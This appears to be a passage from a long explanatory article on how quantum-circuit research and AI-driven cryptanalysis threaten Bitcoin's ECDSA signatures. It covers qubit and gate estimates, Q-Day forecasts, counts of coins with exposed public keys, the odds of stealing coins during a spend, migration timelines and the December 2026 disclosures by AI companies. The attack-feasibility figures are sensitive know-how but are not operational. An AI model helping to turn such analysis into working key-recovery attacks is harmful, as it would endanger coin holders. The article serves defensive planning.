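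Ivezic's 512-qubit floor applies only to circuits that store a point in this usual way. In July he called it a baseline for that representation and "not a hard floor". The floor also doesn't indicate how many gates a circuit would need near 512 qubits.

He made a similar argument about gates. In the standard approach, the number of Toffoli gates grows with the cube of the key length, so he expected further work to bring only constant-factor improvements and the leaderboard scores to level off. But cubic growth doesn't set a minimum gate count for 256-bit keys, and constant-factor improvements can still be large. Between the July cutoff and mid-November, the leading circuit's gate count fell by 44%, while its qubit count rose by 7%.

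## What the lower estimate changes for Bitcoin

By November 2026, the gate count for a complete attack had fallen to about a third of the March figure for Google's low-gate circuit. This brings forward Q-Day, the day a quantum computer can break the public-key cryptography now in use, by less than the headlines suggest. But fewer gates would make a fast quantum computer more dangerous to Bitcoin users once someone had built it.

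### Ben-Sasson's argument about Q-Day

Eli Ben-Sasson of StarkWare told The Block in September that the new estimate moved every forecast of Q-Day earlier. He said people can't keep relying on the older, more reassuring estimate just because nobody has built the computer yet.

He is right that if an attack needs a smaller machine, engineers will reach the necessary size sooner than forecast, unless the forecast already allowed for better circuits. How much sooner depends on how fast the hardware improves. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of physical qubits in the largest machines doubles every two years. Halving the number an attack needs would then bring the date forward by two years, whether the original wait was four years or twenty.

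The competition cut the number of qubits by much less than half, though. By July, most of its lead over Google's circuits was in gates. A whole attack using the July leader, adapted to take its addend from a table, would need about 1,162 logical qubits, 19% fewer than with Google's low-gate circuit. Even if the physical machine shrank by the same percentage, this would save only about seven months at the illustrative rate. An attacker short of qubits would have chosen Google's low-qubit circuit, which needs 1,191 for the whole attack. Compared with that circuit, the July leader saves 2% of the qubits, or less than a month.

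The 893-qubit circuit of October is a larger step. It uses 24% fewer logical qubits, which would equal at most nine or ten months of progress at the same rate.

Better error correction has had a much larger effect. Between Litinski's 2023 estimate and Google's 2026 estimate, the number of physical qubits a superconducting machine would need fell about 19-fold. At the illustrative rate, that reduction is equivalent to more than eight years, only two of which come directly from the smaller circuit. Anyone whose forecast still relied on the 2023 figure had good reason to revise it in March, before the competition opened.

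An attack also needs low error rates, a steady supply of the special states used for Toffoli gates, and a machine that can run without failure until the computation ends. If one of these takes the longest to achieve, reducing the number of qubits won't change when an attack becomes possible. Using fewer gates might still bring that date forward, because the machine wouldn't have to run as long and could tolerate slightly more errors per step.

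No existing machine is close to these requirements. Coinbase's advisory board on quantum computing stressed in June 2026 that no existing quantum computer could break blockchain cryptography. In October, *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026), an article on a cryptocurrency news site, described even Google's reduced estimate of 500,000 physical qubits as far beyond any existing machine.

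### A forecast of 2027 to 2033

In *Brace for impact*, revised in October 2026, Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo (2025) expect a quantum computer to be able to solve the full 256-bit problem between 2027 and 2033. Their forecast depends heavily on assumptions about hardware. They start from the logical qubits and gates that Shor's algorithm needs, then calculate the size of the machine for several error-correcting codes, including the surface code and codes for cat qubits.

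The dates depend on assumptions about the error rate of the physical qubits, the size of the error-correcting codes, and the supply of the states that Toffoli gates use up. The window is therefore a range of scenarios, and the researchers do not present it as a probability that the attack will arrive by 2033. If error rates stopped improving, for instance, the attack might not be possible within the window, however good the circuit was.

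The paper's main purpose is to measure progress towards that point. It sets test problems on curves that use Bitcoin's equation, y² = x³ + 7, and primes of 6 to 256 bits. For each size, a fixed public procedure generates two points, and the task is to find the number that links them. Nobody chose that number beforehand, so nobody can fake a solution by already knowing it.

These problems may give less warning than their number suggests. Ordinary computers can also solve the small ones, and even a 128-bit problem, which takes about 2^64 operations by generic classical methods, is within reach of a large computing cluster. A quantum computer would therefore show a clear advantage only on problems of roughly that size or larger. Because the number of logical qubits grows roughly in proportion to the key length, and the number of gates with its cube, a machine that solved the 128-bit problem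 would already have about half the logical qubits needed for a Bitcoin key, although it would have to run about eight times as many gates. Anyone who waited for such a demonstration before replacing signatures could have little time left.

### Which coins are exposed

A quantum attacker needs the public key, but most modern Bitcoin addresses contain only a hash of it. Neither Shor's algorithm nor any known classical method can efficiently recover the key from the hash. When the owner spends from the address, the key is recorded in the blockchain, where anyone can find it, so any coins the address receives later are exposed.

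Coinbase's advisory board estimated that roughly 7 million bitcoin had visible public keys, The Block reports. Rafael Schultze-Kraft, a co-founder of the data company Glassnode, counted 6.26 million, according to Stone. The table breaks down his count.

| Reason for exposure | Bitcoin | Share of exposed coins |
|---|---|---|
| The owner reused an address | 4.33 million | 69% |
| The type of address reveals the key | 1.94 million | 31% |

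The difference between the two totals matters little, since both are around a third of all bitcoin. Glassnode's count of exposed bitcoin is 31% of the supply, and the board's rounded figure of seven million is about 35%. Any count depends on its date and on how it identifies reused addresses.

That share has grown from 24.8% in early 2021, even though owners can avoid most of the exposure. Someone with coins in a reused address can move them to a fresh one, whose public key stays hidden until they next spend the coins. This would protect many of the 4.33 million coins without any change to Bitcoin's rules.

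The coins exposed by their address type are harder to protect. About 1.71 million of them have stayed in the same addresses since Bitcoin's early years, and many of their owners may have lost their keys or died. Nobody else can move those coins to safety. Bitcoin's other users could leave them for the first attacker with a large enough quantum computer, or change the rules so that an ordinary ECDSA signature no longer moves them. The rule change would also take coins from any owner who still had the key but didn't move them before the deadline.

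### What fewer gates change for coins being spent

Coins with hidden public keys become vulnerable briefly when their owner spends them. The payment reveals the public key, and the next block takes ten minutes on average to arrive. A thief who found the private key in that time could sign a competing payment with a higher fee, which miners might include instead.

IonQ's proposed machine would take weeks to find a private key and the smallest neutral-atom designs would take months, so these machines could threaten only coins whose public keys were already visible. On a fast superconducting machine, the time depends almost entirely on the gate count, and the first half of the computation can be done before the victim's public key is known.

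The next table covers three circuits, using the 15 microseconds per gate that Google's group assumes. Blocks arrive at random, so the chance that none has arrived after t minutes is e^(−t/10). The last column gives this chance at the moment the attacker finds the key.

| Circuit | Gates for the whole attack | Time after the key appears | Chance that no block has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, low-gate, March | 64 million | 8.0 minutes | 45% |
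| Competition leader of July, adapted | 47 million | 5.9 minutes | 55% |
| Guang and colleagues, November | 22.9 million | 2.9 minutes | 75% |

These are upper limits on the thief's chance of success against a payment that would otherwise enter the next block, because the calculation leaves out the time to spot the payment and spread the forged one, and assumes that the quantum computation works the first time. With the March circuit, the payment would have been slightly more likely than not to go through before the thief had the key, but with the November circuit, the thief would usually have the key first.

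The competition therefore affects this kind of theft more than the date of Q-Day. Long and colleagues' circuits and their successors shorten the attack by a large factor but do little to reduce the number of qubits engineers must build. Keeping a public key hidden, the simplest protection available today, would be less useful against a machine that could run these circuits, because owners eventually have to spend their coins, which reveals the key.

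### Why migration has to start before the date is known

Jieyi Long, who led the writing of the competition's paper, argued for urgency more cautiously than Ben-Sasson. "None of this is urgent because an attack is imminent," he told The Block. He sees it as urgent because the remedy takes years and cannot work retroactively.

The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that no known quantum algorithm can solve efficiently. It can't protect messages already sent with older encryption, because an eavesdropper can store them and decrypt them later. Old signatures don't have this problem, because nobody gains anything by forging a signature that the network no longer accepts. But bitcoins stay tied to their old keys until their owners move them. Once an attacker can calculate those keys, the network can't tell the owner's signature from the attacker's, so it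 can't safely ask owners to prove who they are by signing with the old key.

Long's argument doesn't depend on exactly how much the competition lowered the estimate. If moving to new signatures takes five years, for example, the work has to begin at least five years before Q-Day, and nobody knows that date to within five years. A circuit that brings Q-Day forward by a few months would matter only to someone who had planned to finish just before it.

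Bitcoin's preparations for a quantum attack were at an early stage in autumn 2026. A change to Bitcoin's rules starts as a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal, or BIP. Developers discuss the proposal, and the people running the network's software then choose whether to adopt it. According to Stone, BIP-360, the proposal for quantum resistance, was still a draft in late October. Even if it were adopted, each owner would have to move their coins to the new kind of address, and no company or foundation could do it for them.

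The Block reported in September that Ethereum's target for full post-quantum security was December 2029, covering the layers for processing transactions, agreeing on blocks and storing data. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security*, from 1 December, gives mid-2028 as the target for upgrades against quantum and AI attacks. The two dates may refer to different sets of upgrades, or developers may have shortened the schedule during the autumn. Google had set 2029 as the target for post-quantum migration when it published its estimates in March.

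All these dates fall inside the 2027–2033 window of Dallaire-Demers and colleagues. Even the mid-2028 target would be too late if the early end of that window is right. If the late end is right, Ethereum would finish with several years to spare, but Bitcoin would have time only if its community agreed on new rules fairly soon.

AI agents have also worked on defending Bitcoin. In a September 2026 contest, they reduced the estimated cost of a quantum-safe Bitcoin transaction from about $320 to $67. Someone protecting a large holding could easily afford this, but it is far too expensive for ordinary payments. The result supports the view that agents are good at reducing a quantity that a program can measure, whether the work helps an attacker or a defender.

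### Drake's warning about a classical attack

The competition concerns only attacks by a quantum computer. During the autumn, a separate fear began to get more attention: that AI would find a mathematical shortcut for breaking ECDSA on existing computers.

According to Stone, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, one of the organisers of ECDSA.Fail, wrote on 7 October that it was reasonable to prepare for ECDSA to break before Q-Day, "in the worst case in months not years". By a break, he meant recovering a private key in about a week on existing hardware, such as a large cluster of graphics processors. He cited how quickly AI was solving open problems in mathematics, including in hundreds of results that OpenAI released that month.

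The best public methods need about 2^128 operations to find a key on secp256k1. A cluster that performed a billion billion operations per second would complete about 2^79 in a week, so the shortcut he had in mind would have to reduce the work by a factor of about 2^49, or 560 trillion.

The competition's circuits don't help with a classical break. On an ordinary computer, they would only add two points, which any laptop can already do far more efficiently. A classical break would need a new idea about the discrete logarithm problem. Drake argued that AI systems had begun to produce new ideas of this kind in other parts of mathematics.

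Yehuda Lindell, the head of cryptography at Coinbase, replied that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics behind elliptic curves had weakened. He argued that an AI system that proves hard theorems has not shown that it can solve the problem ECDSA relies on. Cryptographers had searched for a shortcut for decades without finding one. This is good evidence that the problem is hard for people, but weaker evidence about what an AI system might find. The two men disagreed mainly about how much weight to give this evidence.

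The Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green shared Drake's concern. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, considered the risk real but advised people not to rush, because he had lost more to botched transfers between wallets than to hackers. Drake had suggested a "bunker mode", in which holders move their funds to fresh addresses that have never sent a payment, so that their public keys stay hidden. Because his scenario assumes an attack that takes a week, this would protect coins even while their owner was spending them. It would not protect them at that point from a fast quantum computer.

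Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly pointed out that bunker mode protects coins only while nobody uses them. He proposed that networks add a backup signature based on hash functions, which they could switch on if ECDSA failed. Networks would then avoid having to change their rules hurriedly during an attack, but developers would have to agree on the backup beforehand.

Some of the public alarm came from a misunderstanding. On 16 October, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had worked out how the US government's standard elliptic curves were generated in the late 1990s. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a co-host of the podcast *Moonshots*, took the post as a sign that AI could probably break cryptographic systems. Anthropic had written that it had found no weakness in those curves, and Bitcoin uses a different curve, secp256k1.

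By the end of November, Drake was more specific about the timing of a classical attack, according to EconoTimes. He said it could happen in 2027 to 2028 if AI improved the relevant mathematics.

### The disclosures of December 2026

The debate changed on 2 December, when the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some current cryptography. The White House cyber office, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the NSA, which breaks codes and protects classified systems, said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". The statement did not name any algorithm. In a separate release, the NSA told the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

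Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call the same day, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. A day later, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster, starting with the systems at highest risk.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a software bug would not remove them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

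Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and to finish critical systems sooner. The earlier migration is probably the clearest public sign of how seriously they take the findings, since a hurried migration is expensive and can disrupt services.

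According to the statement, the findings are also separate from lattice papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards, so many readers had connected those papers with the government's warning. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) explains that outside cryptographers considered the lattice results interesting but no threat to systems in use.

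### Whether the findings affect Bitcoin's curve

Neither the companies nor the US agencies have said whether elliptic curves are among the affected systems. Most of the public discussion relies on inference and unnamed sources.

The most detailed inference is by Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the programming language Go. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, published on the day of the government's announcement, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. The NSA's advisory lists several kinds of algorithm for organisations to look for, including elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. The list omits RSA, and the advisory allows RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes where post-quantum signatures aren't yet available. Valsorda also inferred that the attack is classical,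 because a quantum attack would be a serious threat only if hardware had also advanced greatly, and the advisory doesn't mention any such advance.

His reading is plausible, but the list may include smaller curves because of the NSA's existing rules rather than a new discovery. The advisory describes its examples as algorithms outside the suites that the agency had already approved for national security systems. According to Soghoian, former NSA official Rob Joyce thought that people were reading too much into the advisories.

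Soghoian also collects the other hints. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing, that the matter was serious, and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported that a reliable source had told him P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a system broken if an attack needs fewer operations than the system's designers intended, even if nobody could run it in practice.

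Geller (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI later confirmed the mathematical weaknesses, but this doesn't contradict the experts if the attacks are still impractical.

None of these sources reports that secp256k1, Bitcoin's curve, is affected. Valsorda names P-256 and Curve25519, which have different equations and primes. If he is right that both are weak while the larger P-384 is still usable, the attack probably depends more on a curve's size than on its individual features. Bitcoin's curve is the same size as the two he names, so it would probably be weak too. But if the findings concern only a feature of P-256, or have nothing to do with elliptic curves, Bitcoin's signatures may be as strong as before.

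Lindell's reply to Drake therefore needs updating, though nobody has refuted it. In October, he could say that AI had shown no ability to weaken the mathematics of deployed cryptography. By December, two companies had reported that AI could do this to systems they did not name. Their reports make Drake's general concern about AI look better founded, but his specific warning about ECDSA remains unconfirmed.

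The secrecy also means that Bitcoin users know less about these findings than about the quantum attack. Google published counts of qubits and gates, which let others estimate the size of the machine and the running time. Anthropic and OpenAI have published neither a method nor an estimate of the resources an attack would take. If the findings do concern 256-bit curves, nobody outside the small group with access can calculate how close they come to Drake's figure of one week on a large cluster.
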